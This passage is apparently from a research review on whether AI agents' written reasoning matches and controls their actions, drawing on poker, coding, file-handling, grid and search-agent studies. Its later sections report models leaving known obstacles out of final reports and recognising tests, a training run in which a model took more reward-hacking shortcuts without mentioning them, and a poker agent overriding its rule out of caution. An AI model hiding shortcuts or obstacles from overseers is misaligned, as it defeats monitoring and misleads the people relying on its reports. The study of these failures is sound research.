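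The RepairAgent run with the two contradictory thoughts, on a bug called Compress_13, is better evidence that a mismatch can do harm. After declaring its fix a success at step 5, the agent tried to refine it, but the fix it submitted was empty. At step 6 it declared the fixes a failure, although the correct patch was available by then, and the run continued to step 38. In terms of the split, the empty fix was a garbled call. It probably also explains the contradiction between the two thoughts, because the bug would still be there after an empty fix. The agent then seems to have concluded that the earlier, working fix had failed too.

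These labels do not record where the inconsistency occurs. The annotators asked whether the action faithfully carried out the thought, so an agent that drew a wrong conclusion and acted on it would presumably count as aligned. The rates in the table therefore cover garbled calls and actions that differ from the thought, but provide little information about wrong conclusions.

### Judging that a tool is necessary and calling it

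An agent may also fail to act on a judgement it would state if asked. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this on 1,076 tasks, each in two settings. In one, the model could not carry out the task and had to name the tools it would need. In the other, it worked on the task normally while the researchers recorded which tools it called. They compared both sets of tools with the set the task required. For tasks such as translating or summarising a text, the required set was empty because the researchers assumed that a language model can do these without tools.

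Each task then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the judgement was right and whether the calls were right. The directional gap is

gap = p(judgement right, calls wrong) − p(judgement wrong, calls right)

where p is the percentage of tasks with that outcome. Adding the tasks on which both were right to each term shows that the gap equals the percentage of right judgements minus the percentage of right calls. A positive gap means that the model judges better than it acts. A gap of zero does not mean that judgement and action agree, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On tasks that needed tools for some parts only, GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero, with 4.89% of tasks in each of the two mixed outcomes and 89.40% wrong on both counts.

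On the tasks that required tools throughout, the gaps were very different for two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Instruct version answers directly, while the thinking version reasons at length first.

| Outcome (% of tasks) | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement right, calls right | 53.23 | 92.16 |
| Judgement right, calls wrong | 43.87 | 4.31 |
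| Judgement wrong, calls right | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| Both wrong | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| Directional gap | +42.58 | +1.96 |

The Instruct and thinking versions judged about equally well, with 97.1% and 96.5% right. The gap between judgments and calls was smaller for the thinking version because 94.5% of its calls were right, compared with 54.5% of the Instruct version's. The thinking version's percentages correspond to 255 tasks and the Instruct version's to the full 310, so the two may not have been tested on quite the same set. Even if the thinking version had made wrong calls on all 55 other tasks, its share of right calls would have been 78%, still well above the Instruct version's.

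Li and colleagues conclude that thinking helps the model turn a correct judgement into the corresponding call. Their results on other tasks suggest instead that the thinking version calls tools more readily whatever the task, which helps when every task needs one. On the 398 tasks that needed no tool, the thinking version recognised this more often than the Instruct version (25% against 8%), but it refrained from calling tools less than 20% of the time, compared with about 45% for the Instruct version. The gap between the two rates, recognition minus restraint, was −37.18 for the Instruct version and +6.28 for the thinking version. On the mixed tasks the gap was −4.35 and −9.16 respectively, and both versions got both the judgement and the action wrong at least 80% of the time.

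Reasoning also does not reliably close the gap on tasks where tools are essential. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the largest gap of all 18 models on those tasks, at +44.51.

An unneeded call may also not be much of a failure. Qwen3-Max solved 95.98% of the tasks that needed no tools, even though it avoided tools on only 18.59% of them. The extra calls took time and money but rarely prevented a correct answer.

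### Correct premises, wrong decision

Wang treated the move from reasoning to decision and the move from decision to action as separate steps. Poker suits this because two numbers can represent much of the reasoning. Equity is the agent's estimate of its average share of the pot if the hand were played to the end many times. Pot odds are the amount needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50 before the call, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167.

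For the main test, Wang prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to write four labelled lines before each move, with its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. A program could then check whether the decision followed from the agent's own numbers and whether the move matched the decision. The program also estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and applied a similar rule to get a reference move.

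In one poker hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but the agent decided to call, explaining that its hand had only marginal strength against several opponents. It then called as it had decided, so the inconsistency was between the rule and the decision.

Haiku's moves almost always followed its decision line, but 731 of the 1,928 decisions that the program could read in full differed from the reference move. Of these, 653 contained everything needed to diagnose the difference. Bad equity estimates accounted for 37.8% of the 653, misapplied rules for 33.4%, and close calls for 28.8%. The 218 misapplied rules amount to about 11% of all the fully readable decisions.

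All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications of the rule were too cautious. If Haiku had been bad at comparing two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Wang then added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without qualitative caveats, and the rate of misapplication fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. So Haiku could often make the comparison, but a tendency towards caution overrode the result. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which learned to reason during training, misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, and most of its errors came from poor estimates or close calls.

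These checks depend partly on the reference strategy, although Wang argues that they do not because they compare the agent with itself. The program looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the reference, and it set aside those with poor equity estimates, so the 11% may understate how often Haiku broke its own rule. On the other hand, the rule came from the prompt and is crude. A good player might well call with a middling hand against several opponents, in which case the agent's call would reflect a disagreement with the rule rather than faulty logic.

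The study's warning about measurement applies well beyond poker. A high mismatch rate means little unless the researchers explain how they identified the decisions. The search for phrases such as "should raise", which had greatly inflated Haiku's apparent mismatch rate, found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's responses and was unreliable when a thought listed two options. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, which returns its reasoning separately from its answer, the search found three conclusions in total.

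### Whether the findings conflict

Wang's poker agents nearly always did what they had decided to do, and the coding agents studied by Bouzenia and Pradel were almost as consistent. Wang found contradictions between decision and move in 0.7% to 1.8% of readable responses across three models, while Bouzenia and Pradel found misaligned actions in 1.4% to 3.7% of steps. These two results therefore do not conflict, though Wang's still seems hard to reconcile with the third study. One would expect the coding rates to be a little higher, because a poker agent only has to repeat the name of a move it has just written, while a coding agent has to turn "refine the fix" into a working edit. A rare error can also do much more damage in a coding task, because the next thirty steps may build on it.

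The 43.87% for Qwen3's Instruct version, however, is based on judgements and tool calls from separate runs, so it does not show that the model wrote "I need a tool" and then failed to call one. In the second run, the model may never have considered whether it needed a tool. That would be a failure to use something the model can work out, but not a thought-action mismatch. This reading fits Wang's result, since an agent that writes its judgement down just before acting usually follows it.

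Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking does not fit this account easily. On tasks that needed no tools, it correctly judged that none were needed 45% of the time when asked, but it refrained from calling tools on only 6% of those tasks when it carried them out. Either its reasoning during the tasks supported the calls, or it made the calls against that reasoning. The scores cannot show which happened, because they compare only sets of tools and not the reasoning.

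Researchers test whether an agent's written reasoning produced its action by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. Even perfect agreement between the reasoning and the action would not show that the reasoning produced it.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent's final reply in a turn can also fail to follow from what the agent did and saw. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They roughly equalled GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

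*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the system card's summary, which describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles". Because the agent knows about the obstacle, this differs from evidence neglect, in which it proceeds as if it had never received the error message. For example, an agent might note in a thought that the file with the shop's refund rules is missing, guess that a full refund is allowed, pay the $40 and tell the customer only that it has paid. The payment matches the decision and every sentence of the reply is true, so a search for contradictions finds nothing. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the reply with the whole trajectory and judge which obstacles the customer or the shop needed to hear about.

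OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but leaving out an obstacle does not by itself show that a model intended to deceive. The model might also leave it out because its training favoured short replies or reports of finished work. The effect of the added instructions suggests that the models can often report obstacles when told to, much as Haiku could often apply its rule when told to.

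Users find such omissions particularly hard to notice because they often read only the reply and cannot see the raw reasoning. Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. The summary that Mowshowitz reproduces also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

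## Whether the written reasoning controls the action

The low rates of mismatch in poker and coding do not show whether the written reasoning influenced the actions. The network might have selected the action before generating any text, then produced a thought and an action that both reflect that earlier choice.

### Three premises behind interleaving

The usual explanation for the success of the loop is that thoughts guide actions. It rests on three premises:

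1. A thought adds something to the context that the next action needs.
2. The next action depends on the content of that thought.
3. The thought has to come between actions, after the latest observation, because thinking once at the start would not work as well.

Each of these claims could be false while the others are true. In the kettle example, a thought that repeats the $40 price adds nothing if the order record already shows it. The agent might work out the right refund in its thought but pay $40 for some other reason. One thought at the start could be enough if it covered every case, for instance by planning to refund the card, or to offer store credit if the card has expired.

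ReAct's comparison with acting alone can't separate the effects of the thoughts' content and placement, because Yao and colleagues removed both when they deleted the thoughts from their prompts.

### Moving the thoughts in ReAct's examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, altered the solved examples in prompts for ALFWorld, a simulated household. The prompt normally contains two solved games of the same type as the new one, with thoughts between the actions. In one version, they gathered all the thoughts in each example into one block before its first action. Since an ALFWorld agent sees objects only when it reaches them, they also had to change remarks such as "now I find a spraybottle" to "once I find a spraybottle". In other versions, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to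 the task, reversed the order of the subtasks within each thought, or took both examples from a different type of task.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (% solved) | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Stock phrase instead of thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
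| Subtasks in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the scores of the three OpenAI models by 17 to 20 points, while Claude's score fell by only four games out of 60. The choice of examples mattered far more than anything else. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance came from the similarity between the examples and the new task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts.

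The result about content is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The stock phrase did little harm to the OpenAI models, but it cut Claude's successes from 34 games to 18, and Claude was the best of the four at ordinary ReAct. The weaker models may not have been good enough to use the thoughts. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80% of the time.

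Another limitation is that Verma and colleagues altered the examples in the prompt, but the argument is about the thoughts that the models wrote while playing. A model could read examples full of empty phrases and still write useful thoughts. The study is good evidence about how to prompt the models of early 2024, and it was a fair warning against taking ReAct's explanation for granted. Current agents don't need solved examples in the prompt, so the collapse in the last row has little bearing on them.

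### Taking away the place to think

A more recent experiment removed thoughts from the agent itself. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, with its built-in thinking switched off. Five agents described patterns in each puzzle, then five more each wrote a program to carry out the rule. The program writers had a "think" tool of the kind that Anthropic once promoted.

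Without this tool, the number of puzzles solved fell from 230 to 207 out of 400, with two grids submitted for each puzzle (pass@2 fell from 57.50% to 51.75%). The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 2.50 to 9.00 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cost per puzzle also fell by 32%.

The agents evidently benefited from having room to think, but the experiment does not show why. The tool gave them both extra tokens and a scratchpad separate from the output, and Moghe and Chin point out that they did not isolate the effect of each. Even without the tool, the agents could still write some reasoning in a field of the call that submitted their program.

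The ablation is even weaker evidence about the placement of thoughts. If a program passed at least half of the example pairs but not all, the program writer saw the failures and got one chance to revise it, so a thought could respond to an observation. But when Moghe and Chin removed the revision, pass@2 fell by only 0.75 points, with an interval that included zero. If the think tool had helped mainly by letting agents reason about failed programs, removing the revision should have lowered pass@2 much more, so most of the benefit probably came from thinking before the first program ran.

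### A task in which the facts change

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) designed a task in which the timing of thoughts matters. An agent manages three log files and a report. It has to archive every unlocked log file, leave locked files alone and make sure the report ends up locked. The first observation lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles one lock and announces the file's name, but not whether the file is now locked. If beta.log started out locked and the job has toggled its lock once, the agent has to work out that it may now archive the file.

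The full history of commands and observations stays in the context, so the agent always has the evidence. The tests used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open-weight models that can either reason before a command or issue it directly. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning at every step, the share was 1.4% to 2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4% to 4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

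To find out what caused the improvement, they took 400 saved decisions for each model and varied only the text just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
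| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |

Filler dots did not help, so extra tokens alone don't explain the effect. Fluent reasoning about a different episode did not help either. When given that reasoning, Qwen3-8B made most of its attempts on locked files.

The table of locks is the most informative of these controls because it contains every fact the agent needs. It lowered the share of unsafe attempts, but both models still did much worse than with their own reasoning, and they often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The same happened in the ordinary episodes without reasoning, where 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files concerned a file that was last listed as locked and that no event had toggled since.

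So thoughts do add something the action needs, but missing facts are only part of it. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B with facts when a toggle had made the last written value out of date. Asked directly whether such a file was locked, the model tended to give the old value without reasoning and the new one with it. Reasoning made no difference to Qwen3.5-9B's answers to this question. But an agent that knows a file is locked still has to apply the rule against moving it, and both models also needed help using facts they could already read to choose a command that the rules allowed.

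### Giving the agent reasoning from another version of events

In the same study, Mouseli and Moayedi directly tested whether the action depends on the written reasoning. They made pairs of histories that differed in a single word, which gave the starting state of one log file as either locked or unlocked. Nothing later in the episode changed that state. They let the model write its reasoning for each version, then swapped the two and recorded whether the model moved the file.

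| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B, locked file (114 pairs) | Qwen3-8B, unlocked file | Qwen3.5-9B, locked file (104 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 | 9 | 31 |
| Written for this history | 0 | 45 | 0 | 41 |
| Written for the other history | 43 | at most 2 | 41 | at most 2 |

Neither model moved the locked file when acting on its own reasoning. With reasoning from the other version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41, although the context still listed the file as locked. When the history was changed and the reasoning kept the same, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. In this task, the models followed the reasoning almost completely, even when it contradicted the context.

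The agents followed some parts of their written reasoning more than others. When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to follow the conclusion and the plan, so it may contradict a correct fact stated elsewhere in the reasoning.

The researchers repeated the swap with files whose lock had been toggled once. Qwen3-8B behaved as before, moving a now-locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning. With its own reasoning, it had moved the file in only 12 pairs even when the file was unlocked, so the swap had little to change. These counts are what one would expect if this model's actions followed its reasoning too.

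### Reasoning written before the latest event

The file task also provides the best evidence on placement. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 points at which an earlier reply had correctly stated whether a file was locked. They then compared what the agent did next with and without a new announcement that the background job had toggled that file's lock, which made the earlier statement wrong.

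Agents that did not reason again mostly acted as if nothing had changed. When the earlier note described a file as unlocked and the toggle then locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases. A score measured how far the announcement shifted the agent's moves in the right direction, from 0 for no net response to 1 for a complete one. With new reasoning, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

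This conflicts with the ALFWorld result less than it might appear to. Thoughts between actions should matter when the next action depends on working something out from a new observation, and much less when the agent only has to follow a general plan. A plan such as "find the spraybottle, then take it to the toilet" is just as good at the start of the game as in the middle, but an agent can't work out the state of a lock before the event that changes it.

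Even with new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases, each time after wrongly concluding that it was unlocked. In all 21, the background job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun, so the model had probably been confusing one toggle with another. The action's dependence on the reasoning is a weakness here, because the agent acts on wrong conclusions too.

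Both models are small and come from the same company, and the environment has only four files. Larger models might not follow reasoning that conflicts so plainly with the record. The model would also have been unlikely to write the swapped reasoning itself for that history.

### Splitting a bad move into two parts

A bad action can result from a mistaken view of the situation or from a poor choice given a correct view. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tries to measure the two separately. Its agent moves through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text and has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but nothing from earlier steps. It then reasons and chooses to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

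They needed three quantities. The belief q(s) is a probability for each possible state s, which consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They estimated q(s) with probes on the model's hidden states. The value g(s) represents how strongly the agent's choices seem to favor being in state s. They inferred it from those choices by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would make the observed moves most probable. T(s, a) is the state that results, under the rules of the grid, when the agent takes action a in state s.

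The expected value of an action under the agent's belief is then

Q(a) = Σₛ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

An agent that could learn the true state before moving would expect to get

V = Σₛ q(s) · maxₐ g(T(s, a))

If the agent actually takes action a*, its expected regret is Δ = V − Q(a*). This splits into two parts:

R = maxₐ Q(a) − Q(a*)

I = V − maxₐ Q(a)

Δ = R + I

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. I is the value of information, the value the agent loses by not knowing the state for certain.

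Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.7 that it is in a square where up is the correct move, and with probability 0.3 that it is in one where left is correct. The correct move is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Going up has an expected value of 0.7 and going left has 0.3, so if the agent goes left, R = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With full knowledge it would always get 1, so I = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the total regret is 0.7. If the agent goes up, R is 0 but I is still 0.3, because uncertainty lowers the expected value even for an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs.

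The researchers compared the move the model made when they forced it to answer without reasoning with the move it made after reasoning.

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

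Reasoning lowered R considerably, and the value of I rose. The moves agreed better with the estimated beliefs, although those beliefs had become vaguer. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. This fits the result with the table of locks, where both models also gained more from reasoning than from a correct account of the situation.

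Part of the fall in R may come from a better-fitting set of values rather than a more consistent agent. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made before reasoning and another to the moves made after it. On new states, the earlier set predicted 29.2% of the moves, hardly better than guessing among four directions, and the later set predicted 45.2%. If the inferred values don't match the agent's goals, its moves will look like mistakes.

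After the model reasons, the probes read only the last three tokens, but the model can still use everything it wrote earlier. Vaguer readings at that point therefore do not show that the model has lost information about its position. All of these decisions also come from one model in one fixed layout with 142 possible states, so the sizes of R and I may differ even in another maze.

In three failures, the agent walked into a wall, but the model correctly answered that this direction was blocked when asked separately about the same grid. The researchers found this gap without using any fitted values. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens, and the model may not have worked out the answer when it made the original move.

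### When the agent settles on a move

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also collected forced answers at up to 80 points in the reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions. It defines the commitment point as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move no longer changes. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

In 753 of the decisions, the model explicitly stated its final choice in its reasoning. The forced answers had almost always settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Someone reading along would therefore learn of the decision well after the model had in effect made it.

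The model's preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point, so the reasoning up to then did affect the choice. A harness could not save tokens by stopping the reasoning early, because the commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave the eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference changed again about 9% of the time.

An early preference can still respond to later text, so its presence does not prove that the second half of the reasoning has no effect. In the first of two tests, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the grid's original decision. This was true whether they transplanted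 the first tenth of the reasoning or nine tenths of it.

In the second test, the researchers added one sentence to the model's own reasoning, asserting that its second choice was the correct move, and then forced an immediate answer. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence changed the answer every time. At 0.95 or above, it still changed the answer in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence did so in fewer than 10% overall. These numbers probably overstate the effect of a single sentence in normal use, where the model could look at the grid again and reject the claim.

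Editing the hidden states controlled the action much less reliably than editing the text. A probe could predict fairly accurately how decided the model was from the last dozen tokens of the reasoning. But when the researchers pushed the hidden states at those tokens in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push. Replacing the hidden states entirely with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, but a probe's success on a set of hidden states evidently does not guarantee that editing them will control the action.

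### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The swaps and transplants show that written reasoning can control an action, but not that it includes everything that influences the action. An accident at Google suggests that it may leave some influences out. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

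*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

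A rough calculation shows why the drop of 61% would have been misleading on its own. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and would have mentioned about 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention would have quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement over the same period.

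Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning a less accurate record of the behaviour but did not reduce the behaviour. This is compatible with the strong effects of swapped reasoning, because a model may follow any plan that appears in its context and still be able to take a shortcut without writing a plan for it.

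A written thought is therefore better evidence of what it contains than of what it leaves out. If the shop's agent writes that it will skip the customer's confirmation to close the case sooner, the shop has good reason to expect it to do so. If the agent doesn't mention skipping it, the shop still has to check whether the agent asked for confirmation before paying. How strong the evidence from an omission is depends on how the developer trained the model. In Google's run, a monitor that caught every mention of a shortcut would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. Outsiders usually can't tell how much a monitor would miss in the model they use, because they don't know whether a penalty during training ever affected its reasoning.

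## Retrieved evidence that does not change what the agent does

In the file-archiving task, the small models followed their written reasoning closely even when it contradicted the record. An agent like that acts consistently with its reasoning but still goes wrong whenever that reasoning ignores what the tools returned, a failure called evidence neglect. Most research on evidence neglect concerns agents that search for documents, because researchers can mark in advance which documents contain the answer.

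### Letting each thought choose the next search

One search is enough for many questions, but not for "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", an example from Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia text that a search for it finds does not mention where it was made. The searcher first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then search for the company. Their method, IRCoT, does this as follows:

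1. Search with the question itself and collect a few paragraphs.
2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs and the reasoning so far, and let it write one more sentence of reasoning.
3. Use that sentence as the next query and add the new paragraphs to the collection, up to 15 in all.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model has written eight sentences.
5. Give the collected paragraphs to a separate prompt, which answers the question from scratch.

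IRCoT lets reasoning and retrieval guide each other. With GPT-3, it found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did, across four benchmarks. Answers improved by 7 to 13 points on three of the benchmarks but not on the fourth, probably because GPT-3 already knew much of the material. In a manual check of 40 questions per benchmark, IRCoT halved the number of questions with a false statement in the reasoning on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on another benchmark, compared with a single search. Current search agents still use the idea that reasoning and retrieval should guide each other.

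Using each reasoning sentence as the next search query makes a false sentence more harmful, because it determines what the model reads next. One question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. The performer is Jane Siberry, who was born in Toronto, so the castle is Casa Loma. Without any retrieval, GPT-3 wrote that the performer was the band The The, placed its birth in London and answered with the Tower of London. If IRCoT had written the same first sentence, its next query would have been about The The, and the new paragraphs would have described the wrong musicians. IRCoT got this question right because its first search uses the question itself, before any reasoning.

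In IRCoT, a fixed program turns every sentence into a query. Later search agents learn when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Search-R1 as its standard example. Search-R1 writes its thoughts, queries and final answer in separate tagged blocks, and receives search results in another. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a final answer that exactly matches the reference. A false thought no longer automatically becomes a query, but the agent still bases its queries on its thoughts.

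### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

If the shop's agent never opens the kettle's order record, or opens a different one, it has failed to retrieve the evidence, much as ReAct did when its searches returned nothing useful. If it reads the right record and still writes that the delivered kettle is in transit, it has neglected the evidence. Better searching would help when the agent opens the wrong record, but not when it ignores the right one.

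Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Searcher*, put this distinction formally. Let E be the smallest set of facts needed to answer the current query, o the latest observation, and K the facts from o on which the agent bases its next action. Then

retrieval succeeds if E ⊆ o

use succeeds if E ⊆ K

Retrieval is incomplete if o contains only some of the facts in E, and mismatched if it contains none of them. Evidence neglect occurs when a fact from E is in o but missing from K.

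A trajectory shows o but not K, so measuring neglect requires a visible substitute for K. Researchers have used the correctness of the final answer, a mention of the evidence in later text, a judge's verdict on a thought, and the action that follows. These substitutes produce quite different estimates of how common neglect is.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used the final answer to judge whether retrieved evidence affected the agent. They ran six agents built on open-weight models, all with the same harness and search engine. The agents were tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the relevant documents for each question, including an average of 2.9 "gold" documents from which one can derive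 the answer.

Liu and Zhu call a failure a retrieval gap if no gold document appeared in the agent's results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the six agents. Utilization gaps made up 52.0% of failures for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K2.6 stands out because it rarely failed to find the documents, not because it used them especially badly. It failed on 30.8% of the questions, and utilization gaps affected about 16% of all questions. Utilization gaps made up a smaller share of Tongyi DeepResearch's failures, but it failed much more often, so they affected about 21% of its questions.

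The count of five out of six also depends on whether unfinished runs are included. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38.0% of the questions, mostly because its context had filled up, and in many of those runs it had already found a gold document. If only answered questions are counted, retrieval gaps fall from 56.9% to 39.0% of its failures, and the count drops to four out of six. For Kimi K2.6, the share falls from 48.0% to 24.4%.

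A utilization gap can have causes other than evidence neglect. A failure counts as a utilization gap if the agent found at least one gold document, even if the answer also required another that it never found. In 43.2% of the utilization gaps of gpt-oss-120b, the weakest agent, a required document was missing in this way. Search results also showed at most the first 512 tokens of each document, so an agent may never have seen the relevant sentence. And some questions are hard even with all the evidence. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the relevant documents directly, it still got 12.5% wrong.

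On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest.

Agents also kept searching after they had found the first gold document, and 57.9% to 74.0% of these later searches returned no new relevant document. Across all searches, the share was higher, at 77.5% to 93.6%, although few queries repeated the previous one almost word for word. A search that finds no new relevant document doesn't by itself show that the agent overlooked what it had found, because the agent doesn't know which documents the annotators marked as relevant. A search that only confirms an answer also counts as adding nothing.

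### Where the queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives a much less favourable account of how agents use what they find. The study also ran search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, but it traced where the key information in each query first appeared. A query counted as model-originated if that information appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result contained it. For every model traced, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share exceeded 60% late in the search.

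After a search returned a document that supported the answer, all four agents used that evidence less than a third of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds of the loop. The rates were 24.7% for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

In another test, the researchers removed every supporting document from the collection and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. They gave each model four attempts per question and compared the results with those the same models got when answering from memory, without tools.

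| Model | From memory (% answered in at least one of four attempts) | Searching without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

The researchers conclude that agents guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it. The high scores without tools show that a search benchmark can reward what a model already knows. But the fall in the right-hand column does not fit well with agents ignoring their search results. Such agents would have kept their correct answers instead of losing them after reading useless documents. The prompts may also explain part of the fall. Without tools, the prompt told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the usual search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid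 unsupported speculation.

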